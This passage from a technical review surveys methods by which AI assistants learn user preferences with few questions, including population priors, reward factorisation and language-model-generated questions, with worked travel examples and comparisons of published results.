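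Wang and Boutilier compared ways of choosing questions in a simulated auction with 27 possible decisions. Picking the question with the best worst-case improvement did badly because it always stopped within five questions, once every remaining question had at least one answer that would not reduce the maximum regret. Picking the question with the best expected improvement worked much better. The actual loss fell below 10% after five questions and almost to zero within 20.

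That better method needs probabilities for the answers, but it uses them only to choose questions. If the probabilities are wrong, the system may ask more questions, but its guarantee still holds. In a test on flights from Toronto to San Francisco, with a roughly correct prior, four questions were enough to find the best flight for every simulated user. The guarantee requires error-free answers, though, and Wang and Boutilier left the handling of wrong answers to later work.

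*Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) presents a related method that tolerates some inconsistent answers. The method chooses each question to raise the utility that the final recommendation would provide if the user's answer and true preferences were the least favourable possible.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on 193 online workers, who compared policies for giving scarce hospital beds to COVID-19 patients. Each person answered one set of questions chosen by the method and another chosen at random, then picked between the two resulting recommendations. The method beat random questions by 21% at recommending the policy people preferred. This is better evidence than a simulation, although random questions are a weak baseline.

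Guaranteeing a good result for every possible user takes more questions than getting a good result for most users. In the auction, it took about 20 questions to guarantee a loss below 10%, but the actual loss was below 10% after five. A system that keeps asking until it has the guarantee uses most of its questions to rule out users it will rarely meet.

### Who loses when a system asks little

Park and colleagues studied what happens to those rarer users. In their model, an assistant has to get n yes/no preferences right, such as the features of an email or an itinerary. There are two groups of users with opposite tastes, and each person departs from their group's taste on any one preference with probability p. The assistant knows these facts about the population but not which group a user is in. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest:

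utility = n − k − number of wrong guesses

Each question therefore costs as much as one correct guess is worth. With ten preferences, the formula gives these average utilities:

| Population | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, p = 10% | 5.0 | **7.4** | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Equal groups, p = 40% | **5.0** | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 90% in one group, p = 10% | **8.2** | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

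When the groups are equal and people mostly follow their group's taste, one answer reveals the group fairly reliably and improves the other nine guesses. When people depart from their group's taste 40% of the time, an answer is weak evidence of their group, and knowing the group helps little in guessing their other preferences. When 90% of users belong to one group, the assistant can assume that everyone does. More questions can be worth asking if there are more preferences to guess. With 30 preferences, 90% of users in one group and p at 5%, two questions are best by a small margin.

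The average of 8.2 in the last row hides a large gap. Without any questions, users in the majority get nine of their ten preferences on average, and users in the minority get one. The assistant could reduce the gap by asking everyone one question and following the answer, or by asking a second question only when the first answer is unusual for the population:

| Policy | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
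|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| One question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| One question, and a second after an unusual answer | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

A single question would leave each minority user 6.4 better off and each majority user 1.6 worse off. The majority is nine times as large, so a system that maximises the average doesn't ask it. Adapting the number of questions to the user recovers some of the loss in the average, but the average is still highest when the system asks nothing. Chajewska and colleagues' program has a milder form of the same weakness, because its prior also comes from the population and its threshold also applies to an average.

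Park and colleagues then account for inequality between users. Their measure of welfare has a parameter γ, which works much like the p in the power mean. When γ is zero, welfare is the plain average, and as γ rises, the worst-off users count for more. At higher values of γ, the assistant may do best to hedge, for example by including both museums and restaurants in one itinerary.

When p is low, the best number of questions at first rises with γ but eventually falls back to zero, because in this model the burden of a question equals the value of the preference it settles. The worst-off user is one for whom every guess is wrong, which is more likely when the assistant makes fewer guesses.

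This reversal disappears when the penalty for each question is smaller. Park and colleagues used a survey of 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and had a program work out all ten preferences. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking four questions gave the highest average welfare. Nine were best at a γ of 5, and all ten at a γ of 10. Asking about all ten gives everyone a utility of 7, while asking only four favours people with common tastes.

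The sushi data also show the danger of looking only one question ahead. Average welfare did not rise until the third question. A program that stopped when the benefit of the next question didn't justify asking it would probably have asked nothing.

Park and colleagues assume that answering is equally burdensome for everyone and that the assistant knows exactly how common each taste is. A language model that underestimates the size of a minority would ask even fewer questions than the number their model gives.

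An assistant can also serve people with unusual tastes by letting users correct the result afterwards. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed this, their assistant asked fewer questions and needed less input from users in total, even counting the corrections. But users with unusual tastes have more to correct. In the example with ten preferences, a minority user would have about nine things to correct and a majority user about one.

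## How much can answers from other people save?

People's preferences are often correlated. A traveller who pays extra for low emissions is more likely than average to enjoy night trains, so an assistant that knows the first preference can guess the second without asking. It can learn these correlations from a *population prior*, a prior fitted to the answers of many other people. The prior also lets the assistant guess what a new user wants before the first question.

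### One answer, several predictions

Suppose the travel assistant wants to know how much a user values low emissions, night trains, hotels with an environmental label, and aisle seats. It measures each preference in standard deviations above or below the population's average, so an average user scores 0 on all four. The simplest linear model assumes that one hidden number z, here something like concern for the environment, lies behind the preferences:

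v_c = b_c × z + e_c

Here v_c is the user's preference for feature c, b_c is how strongly this preference depends on z, and e_c is the part that does not depend on z. Both z and e_c follow bell-shaped distributions centered on 0. Across the population, z has variance 1 and e_c has variance 1 − b_c², so each preference also has variance 1. The assistant estimates the b values in advance from people who have answered every question.

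If a new user then gives an error-free answer v_a about feature a, Bayes' rule gives

estimate of z = b_a × v_a

prediction for another feature c = b_c × b_a × v_a

The answer also removes a share (b_a × b_c)² of the variance in the prediction for c. Suppose the user values low emissions 1.5 standard deviations more than the average person:

| Preference | b | Prediction before | Prediction after | Variance removed |
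|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 (the answer) | 100% |
| Night trains | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Labelled hotels | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 23% |
| Aisle seats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

After several answers, the assistant combines them and gives more weight to those that depend most on z:

estimate of z = sum of [b_a × v_a / (1 − b_a²)] / (1 + sum of [b_a² / (1 − b_a²)])

If the user turns out to like night trains only an average amount, the estimate of z falls from 1.2 to 0.89, and the prediction for labelled hotels falls from 0.72 to 0.53.

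Even if the assistant knew z exactly, 64% of the variance in people's liking for labelled hotels would remain unexplained, because that part doesn't depend on z. The assistant can learn that part only by asking about hotels.

One hidden number is too few for most purposes, so real systems use a short list of numbers, called a vector. The product b_c × z then becomes a weighted sum, β_c1 × z_1 + β_c2 × z_2 + …, with different weights for each preference.

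### Five questions about fifteen preferences

Bose and colleagues built their system for personalising an assistant's answers, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), on this idea. Its best version is even simpler than the hidden-number model. The vector z is just a record of the conversation, which notes for each preference whether the user has answered and what they said. A Bayesian linear regression, fitted to complete profiles of other users, predicts each remaining preference from that record:

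prediction for c = μ_c · z, with variance zᵀ Σ_c z + σ²

Here μ_c holds the estimated weights, Σ_c describes how uncertain those weights are, and σ² is the variation that the other preferences can't explain. Each regression has 29 parameters, and about 400 regressions cover all the preferences in the experiment, for a total of roughly 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language models that CAPE was tested against.

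One of CAPE's rules for choosing a question scores each one by how much its answer should reduce the total variance of all the *other* predictions. In the travel example, the question about emissions scores 0.54, night trains 0.49, labelled hotels 0.41 and aisle seats 0. The assistant would therefore ask about aisle seats last, even though no other question could reveal that preference.

The tests used problems from medicine, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. The problems had definite answers, but users differed in how they wanted the explanation written. A language model played each user, following a hidden profile of preferences. It answered questions briefly and volunteered nothing. The system asked five questions and predicted the whole profile. A separate language model wrote a response to fit the prediction, and another model scored how well the response matched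 the true profile. On the scale below, 0 is the score of a response written without any information about preferences, and 100 is the score of one written with the full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
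| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Most of CAPE's score came from knowing what people want on average, which takes no questions. The five questions added only 4 to 6 points, or 16–29% of the points still missing.

Reinforcement learning did worse than the population average on three of the four sets, even though it had trained on the same profiles. The model received a single score at the end of each conversation and had to infer from that score which questions had helped. With 15 preferences and five questions, there are 360,360 possible sequences. On the mathematics problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions. CAPE avoided this problem because it learned from every individual preference in the profiles.

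Bose and colleagues give an example with two users, one who likes casual explanations and one who likes formal ones. CAPE and a model trained by reinforcement learning both first asked about conversational tone, which the second user strongly rejected. CAPE then asked that user about formal definitions and went on to find all three of their preferences. The reinforcement learning model asked about academic citations, as it did with the other user, and found none of the three preferences.

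CAPE needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. The largest ratios are for the social and common-sense problems, where the reinforcement learning model still scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. Since that model also scored below the population average there, these ratios mostly reflect its poor performance.

### Eight questions from a survey of values

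CAPE learns how people like their explanations written. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to moral, religious and political values. The researchers took the World Values Survey answers of 5,652 people in the United States and Britain and turned them into choices between first-person statements, such as one saying that religion is important in the person's life and one saying that it isn't. A neural network learned to summarise a person's answers as 32 numbers, with a measure of uncertainty for each. A second network converts these numbers into a small adjustment to a language model's internal activations, intended to make the model answer new questions as that person would.

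VISTA chooses questions by the predictive score, which is higher for questions whose answers help to predict later ones. It stops when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of the first question's score. The researchers tested it on 848 people whose answers it had not trained on, and measured how much of the *available gain* it achieved, which is the improvement in accuracy from using a person's full set of answers. It achieved 43.5% of this gain after one question and 70.1% after two. It stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, having achieved 93.5% of the gain.

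A standard adaptive test stopped after an average of 6.7 questions and achieved 31% of the gain. The best of five stopping thresholds raised this to 42%. That test places each person on a single scale, which poorly summarizes views on subjects as different as religion, immigration and science. VISTA's advantage may therefore come as much from its richer model of people as from its choice of questions.

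The available gain was small in absolute terms. VISTA beat the best version of the adaptive test by 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which was 51% of that gain. This implies that a full set of answers improved accuracy by only about three points, and the first question by a little over one.

A related test with full sets of answers shows where much of the potential benefit went:

| Predictor | Average person's hidden numbers | The right person's hidden numbers |
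|---|---|---|
| Network that infers the hidden numbers | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Language model with the adjustment | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Knowing the person raised the small network's accuracy by 6.2 points but the language model's by only 1.6. Even the personalised language model did worse than always giving the most common answer, which would have been right 73% of the time. Putting all of a person's answers into the prompt instead gave 62.3% accuracy. Using the small network directly would have been better for predicting survey answers.

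The second survey, PrimeX, covered 858 Americans' opinions on subjects such as medicine and risk, and their general beliefs about the world. Xu and colleagues kept the network they had trained on the World Values Survey and retrained only the part that adjusts the language model. VISTA achieved 62.5% of the gain and stopped after about a quarter of the questions. The standard adaptive test achieved 58.3% after nearly ten questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

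In these experiments, the researchers took answers from people who had completed a long questionnaire and revealed them to the system one at a time. Nobody answered a shortened questionnaire. The results show how well a few recorded answers predict others from the same survey, but people might answer differently if an assistant asked them eight questions in a chat.

### When nobody has listed the features

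Both CAPE and VISTA start from a list of questions that other people have already answered. An assistant that writes emails or explanations may have only a record of which of two texts each person preferred. *Reward factorisation* learns the features from such records. It gives each response y to a request x a score for user u:

r_u(x, y) = λ_1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_J × φ_J(x, y)

This is the travel assistant's weighted sum again, with the user's weights now called λ. Here a neural network learns the features φ from many people's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula, instead of someone choosing them. The features then stay fixed, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights.

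*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called PReF. About six features were enough to describe its users, and adding more brought little improvement. When the researchers asked a language model to name the features in one dataset, it gave labels such as "informal vs. formal".

PReF chooses its next question much as the polyhedral method does, by finding the direction in which the user's weights are most uncertain. A language model then writes two responses that differ as much as possible in that direction, and the user picks the one they prefer.

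Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it that PReF had personalised. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). This is direct evidence that 15 answers can improve what an assistant writes for real people, even though PReF's features had been learned entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers never saw responses tailored to someone else, so part of the 67% may come from changes that most people would like.

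In tests with simulated labels, a few comparisons also worked better than a written description. Participants in PRISM, a study of how 1,500 people from 75 countries judge language models, had described how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these descriptions beat the standard ones 62% of the time. PReF's responses beat the standard ones 77% of the time after five comparisons and 80% after ten.

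*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but requires the weights to be positive and sum to 1. Its tests used only recorded or simulated choices. For each new user, it learned from nine choices in the simulation, 50 in a dataset where people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and about four in PRISM. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) later repeated these tests with a different language model. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. The shared model makes the same prediction for everyone.

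| Data | Original test: shared model | Original test: LoRe | Later test: shared model | Later test: LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Reddit summaries | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

LoRe's ten-point advantage on PRISM disappeared in the later test. The original version added a small layer to a large reward model already trained to judge responses, while the later one retrained a much smaller language model, so its features were probably worse. PReF also did worse with new users, predicting 94% of choices for the simulated users in its training data but only 81% for new ones, which was less than the shared model.

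Lee and colleagues blame the fact that both methods estimate each new user's weights from that user's choices alone. With four choices and several weights, the estimate is very uncertain, but the methods treat it as exact. Lee and colleagues' method represents each user as a probability distribution that narrows as the user makes more choices, and it uses patterns learned from other users to keep the estimate plausible. It predicted 95.1% of the new simulated users' choices. On PRISM it reached 61.6%, only 1.4 percentage points better than making the same prediction for everyone.

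### A good prior or a good question?

CAPE's designers tested its prior and its choice of questions separately. When they removed the learned correlations, performance stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. With the correlations intact, five randomly chosen questions closed 21% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge, compared with 24% for five adaptively chosen ones. It took six random questions to match five adaptive ones.

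Even this saving of one question is uncertain. On the judge's original 1-to-5 scale, choosing questions at random scored within 0.01 of the best adaptive rule on all four sets of problems, and scores varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between repeated trials. On the mathematics problems, always choosing the question with the highest information gain did slightly worse than choosing at random.

Random questions did well even though each user cared about only two to four of the 15 preferences, and five random questions would find just one of three such preferences on average. The learned correlations let each answer improve the estimate of the user's whole profile, so the choice of question matters less. Market researchers had found something similar two decades earlier, when polyhedral questions lost most of their advantage once the analysis also used other people's answers.

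PReF gained much more than CAPE from choosing its questions. On simulated users, 15 adaptive questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. PReF gets its features from population data, but those data provide little information about a new user's weights, which start near zero, so there is more to learn from the early answers. It can also write a new pair of responses for each question, while CAPE has to choose from a list of 15. Sharing the features still saved far more than choosing the questions did. A model trained separately for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to reach the same accuracy.

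An assistant for a new task may have no population data, and collecting it requires other people to answer questions. CAPE learned from complete profiles, so somebody had to answer all the questions that its later users could skip. Arcanjo and colleagues measured how many people's answers a language model can replace. They asked the model, for example, what a traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the reply into a prior for that traveller's weights. They then compared this prior with priors fitted to surveys of different sizes.

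Across seven datasets, the language model's prior was as good as one fitted to the answers of between about six and 40 people, when measured by the probability it gave to the choices users went on to make. When measured by the share of choices it predicted correctly, it matched a prior fitted to at most about six people on all but one dataset. A service with a few dozen users should therefore usually replace the language model's prior with one fitted to their answers. On most datasets, describing only the task to the model worked almost as well as also describing the user's characteristics, so the model mainly contributed knowledge of what people in general want.

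The language model was also far too confident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, then had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from users' choices. They eventually ignored the model's uncertainty estimates and used the same broad spread for every preference.

### Users who don't fit the pattern

Arcanjo and colleagues point out that a population prior built from real answers is valid only if the new user comes from the same population and faces a comparable task. Even then, it can mislead the assistant about individuals.

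A user who is unusual only in degree is easier to learn about. Suppose a traveller's z is 3, far above average, and all their preferences match it exactly. The prior pulls the first estimate towards the average, to 1.9. Answers about night trains and labelled hotels raise it to 2.2 and then 2.3. The assistant underestimates z for a while, but each answer brings the estimate closer to 3.

An unusual combination of preferences is harder to detect. A user might value low emissions at 1.5 but consider environmental labels on hotels a marketing trick, and rate hotels with those labels at −1. Before asking any questions, the assistant would have predicted 0, an error of 1. After the answer about emissions, it predicts 0.72, and the error grows to 1.72. About 5% of people who give the same answer about emissions differ from the prediction by at least this much, in either direction.

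The assistant has no sign that anything is wrong. In this linear model, the remaining variance depends on which questions the user has answered, not on the answers, so the assistant becomes just as confident about this user as about a typical one. If it stops asking when the variance is low enough, it will stop at the same point for both. More questions about trains and emissions won't fix the prediction for hotels.

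VISTA's results show how often this kind of guess fails with real survey answers. Xu and colleagues separated the answers that matched the most common one from those that didn't. The changes in this table compare the language model with a version that used the average person's hidden numbers:

| | World Values Survey | PrimeX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were minority views | 27% | 38% |
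| Accuracy on minority views | 40.7% | 24.4% |
| Change from personalising, minority views | +6.4 points | +11.2 points |
| Change from personalising, majority views | −0.3 points | −3.7 points |

Learning about the person helped most on questions where they disagreed with the majority, so combining a population prior with some of a user's answers serves unusual users better than the population average alone. But the system still got most minority views wrong, and because nearly all the questions had two options, a coin flip would have done better on those answers. Personalising also made predictions less accurate when people held the majority view, because their other answers sometimes led the system to expect them to disagree. On the World Values Survey, this drop in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

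Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how well a person's answers fit the patterns in the population, and asking more questions when the fit is poor. In the travel example, if a user cares strongly about emissions but dislikes night trains, that would suggest the usual correlations may not hold for them. VISTA doesn't do this yet. CAPE's designers recommend telling users when a response relies on preferences they never stated, and letting them correct those guesses. They also warn that correlations learned from a population can carry its social biases.

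## How can a language model put informative questions into ordinary words?

CAPE and VISTA use a fixed list of questions, and the travel assistant uses a fixed list of features. If a user's main concern, such as a fear of flying, is on neither list, these systems will attribute the user's choices to something else.

A language model can help because it has learned a lot about what people worry about and can process replies in ordinary language. Some developers let the model choose and phrase the questions itself. Others have it suggest features, possible users or questions, then use a Bayesian calculation to choose which question to ask.

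### Letting the model ask freely

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the first approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE) and first described in 2023. A prompt tells the model, GPT-4, what to find out, shows it the conversation so far and asks for the most informative next question. The system never calculates a question's information gain. A second prompt later gives the model the whole conversation and asks how likely the user is to say yes to a new case.

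One version of GATE wrote examples for the user to judge, one asked yes/no questions, and one asked open questions. Li and colleagues had also tried letting users chat with the model without restrictions, but it tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task. They tested the three versions on three tasks:

| Task | What the model had to predict | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Whether the participant would want to read an article | 16 |
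| Moral judgement | Whether the participant thinks stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in a given situation | 28 |
| Email addresses | Whether a string of characters looks to the participant like a valid address | 54 |

Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one method, so the study limited time rather than the number of questions. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, others labelled existing articles, which the system picked either at random or for variety. Li and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. Their main score was based on the probability that the model gave to each participant's actual answers, and was higher for methods that raised this probability early.

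Open questions beat every alternative for articles and email addresses, but only matched the written paragraphs for moral judgements. Much of the advantage was speed, and although the GATE methods were generally still ahead at the end of the five minutes, the margin was often not statistically significant. When Li and colleagues gave the same conversations to the newer GPT-4o, open questions were still clearly ahead for articles but fell behind for email addresses.

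Participants found answering the model's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and usually less, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge an example. The people who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. Their average rating of their own coverage, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 after they saw the moral cases. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

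A model that asks freely has no explicit record of what it still needs to learn, so it can get stuck on one subject. Li and colleagues saw this with Mixtral, an open-weight model. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten questions. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running could help people prepare for a post-apocalyptic emergency.

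### Scoring comparisons between features

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the missing calculation. Their system, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), was an early attempt to combine a language model with expected information gain:

1. The language model reads a description of the task, lists ten relevant features and ranks them by importance.
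2. The system gives each feature an unknown weight, with a prior centred on zero. The prior is wider for features that the model ranked higher, because these probably affect people's choices more.
3. The system considers comparisons between two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. Ten features allow 990 such comparisons.
4. The language model turns the chosen comparison into a question and writes an example of each option.
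5. The user picks an option, and the system updates the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula.

To predict a choice between two new items, the language model fills in the ten features of each item, and the Bayesian part of the system compares their utilities. For travel, the model might list "avoids flying" and "few changes" alongside cost, time and emissions, so a fear of flying would have its own weight. OPEN could then offer the user a choice between a cheap trip without a flight and a fast one with few changes.

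Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on people, with about 40 in each group. Participants answered questions about their taste in news for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 *New York Times* pairs. OPEN's questions led to better predictions of these choices than comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without the calculation. The Bayesian model also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers.

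The phrasing mattered too. One group saw the chosen comparisons as raw lists of features, with ones and zeros showing which features each option had. Their answers led to much worse predictions, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

The same experiment shows a drawback of closed questions. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons, including the ones OPEN had chosen. OPEN still did best overall, but only because its Bayesian model made better predictions, and that model couldn't use free-text answers. The experiment therefore compared closed questions and a better prediction method with open questions and a worse one, so it doesn't show whether combining open questions with Bayesian prediction would work best.

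### When each possible user is a description

OPEN still fixes its list of ten features before the first question. BED-LLM, the system that Choudhury and colleagues built, has no list. Each possible user is a short text, such as a paragraph about someone's taste in films. Before each question, BED-LLM goes through these steps:

1. The language model writes a varied batch of descriptions that could fit the user.
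2. For each description, the model estimates how likely such a user would have been to give the answers so far. The system discards descriptions that make any of those answers too unlikely, and treats the rest as equally probable.
3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question and each description, the model estimates the probability of every answer. The system uses these numbers to calculate the expected information gain, and asks the question with the highest score.

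Suppose four descriptions of a traveller remain, and the model estimates these chances of a "yes":

| Question | Nervous flyer | Has a meeting at nine | Travels with a toddler | Student on a tight budget | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $50 more to avoid a change? | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Do you have to arrive by a fixed time? | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.41 bits |
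| Do you prefer a window seat? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The assistant would ask about the change, even though none of the descriptions mentions how many changes the user would accept. The model fills that gap with its general knowledge of people.

Choudhury and colleagues mainly tested BED-LLM on the game of 20 Questions, with another language model answering. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 questions:

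| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks freely | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons in writing before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Model picks the best of BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| System picks the question that splits the possibilities most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM without discarding inconsistent possibilities | 25% | 52% | 19% |
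| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six language models, BED-LLM's success rate was 37 percentage points higher on average than that of a model asking freely. But language models often produce possibilities that contradict the conversation. In one game, GPT-4o-mini learned that the target was a man and still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. If the set of possibilities is wrong, even an exact calculation of information gain finds only the best question for that set. For animals and things, the version of BED-LLM that kept inconsistent possibilities did worse than a model with no calculation.

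In a test on film preferences, BED-LLM asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films, which a language model playing the user rated. Its recommendations scored higher than those of a model asking questions freely, but the improvement was smaller than in the guessing game. Uncertainty sampling did no better than asking freely, probably because a person with a given taste in films could answer many questions either way.

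### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM uses language models without further training, but a service with records of earlier users can train a model on those records. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) train a language model on many people's complete lists of questions and answers, shuffling each list so that the model learns to predict any answer from any combination of others. For a new person, the system simulates possible answers to each candidate question and measures how much those answers would reduce its uncertainty about the ones it hasn't yet seen.

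This is close to the predictive score that VISTA uses, but the model works directly on the text of the questions, so nobody has to decide which hidden numbers describe a person. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, opinion polls and assessments of students' skills, and it predicted unseen answers better than the alternatives in all three. But the method needs many past answers, which a new assistant won't have.

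In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Google researchers Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask people about their taste in films. They start with a complete profile of someone's taste. A large language model orders the facts in it from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then remove the facts one by one, starting with the most specific. Each removal gives a training example that pairs the incomplete profile with the question that would reveal the fact just removed. A smaller model trained on these examples learns to ask about genres and decades first, then directors, and finally details such as special effects.

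Training raised the overlap in wording between the reconstructed profile and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, in conversations of up to ten questions with a simulated user. This doesn't show that the questions were the most informative ones, because the researchers chose the general-to-specific order as a convention and measured matching words, not better recommendations. They also trained the simulated user and the questioning model on the same set of questions. An untrained simulated user more often failed to find the answer in its own profile, and scores were lower.

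### An interview before the comparisons

Some newer systems begin with open questions to find out what matters to the user, then switch to comparisons to measure how much.

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) describes a system for people looking for a home. A language model first interviews the user, notes firm limits such as a maximum rent, and ranks the features of a home by importance. The system draws a set of weights based on this ranking and uses them to answer five comparisons itself, then asks the user to answer 25 more. To make learning easier, a neural network compresses the 12 features of each home into six numbers.

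Eichelbeck and colleagues tested the system on listings from Madrid, with language models playing four types of home seeker. They compared three starting points by how many pairs of homes the system ranked correctly at the end:

| Starting point | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model states the weights directly | 48.8% |
| Language model ranks the features, and the system draws weights | 61.3% |
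| The same hand-made weights for everyone | 60.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that the ranking improved accuracy by 25%, but this is relative to the directly stated weights, which did no better than guessing. Compared with hand-made weights, the gain was 0.8 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the hand-made weights suited most of their simulated users, since nearly everyone prefers a lower price. The published formula may also help explain the small gain. It draws every weight from a distribution centred on zero, so a high rank for rent shows that rent matters to the user, but not that they want it to be low.

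*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two kinds of question more thoroughly, in a system that recommends investment portfolios. The system first looks for *dimensions* in what the user says, such as tolerance for risk or concern about sustainability. It then chooses among several types of question by their expected information gain. It can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule such as a maximum level of risk. Its population prior comes from a national survey of investors.

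GUIDE also turns free text into evidence, which OPEN could not do. A language model scores how strongly the user's statement supports or opposes each dimension, and the system uses these scores to change the probabilities of different weights by a limited amount. If a statement doesn't fit any existing dimension, the model can propose a new one, but GUIDE accepts it only if it corresponds to measured features of the portfolios. A travel assistant with this design could add a dimension for avoiding flights, but not one for friendly staff unless it had data on staff.

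Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five types of simulated investor, 75 portfolios and 15 questions. The table shows the average regret, the utility that the investor lost by not getting their best portfolio:

| System | After 1 question | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, no population prior or search for dimensions | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
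| The same, with the population prior | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| The same, with the prior and the search for dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

The population prior made no difference by itself. The large early improvement appeared only when GUIDE also searched for dimensions in what the user said, so learning what the user cared about seems to have mattered more than knowing what investors care about on average. The extra question types helped very little in the first five questions and made results worse later. By the end, full GUIDE's regret was three times that of the version that used only comparisons. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of a different type disturbed estimates that were already good. In normal use, GUIDE would stop before this happened.

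OPEN's poor result is evidence against its features more than against its method of choosing questions. It described each portfolio with ten yes/no features that a language model had made up, while GUIDE used measured quantities. Language models that asked questions freely were stronger rivals to GUIDE than OPEN was. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors and was only competitive with them for the other three.

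### What the translation can lose

All the scored methods rely on estimates of how people answer, and a language model's estimates can be badly wrong. The question about avoiding a change scored 0.53 bits because the model estimated that each type of user would give the typical answer 90% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, the question provides only about a third as much information.

Overconfidence also causes lasting errors when a system discards possibilities, as the original polyhedral method does. If the model wrongly considers a user's answer too unlikely for someone who fits the correct description, BED-LLM rejects that description. It checks new descriptions against all earlier answers, so it would reject the correct one again whenever the model suggested it.

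GUIDE's designers found that some types of question were expected to yield large information gains but rarely did. They now record how often each type reduces uncertainty and lower that type's scores accordingly. This corrects how the system chooses the next question, but not how it interprets the answer.

Rewording a question can change its meaning without the system detecting it. Suppose the calculation selects the choice between the $100 coach and the $260 train, which saves 70 kg of carbon. The language model might ask, "Would you pay a bit more for a greener trip?" A user who takes "a bit more" to mean $40 will agree if emissions matter to them at least 0.6 times as much as cost. But the system records that they would pay $160, which would mean that emissions matter at least 2.3 times as much. The safest remedy is to keep the numbers in the question, even if it sounds less natural. OPEN's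 invented examples carry a similar risk, because a user may like an example article for reasons unrelated to the two features it is meant to illustrate.

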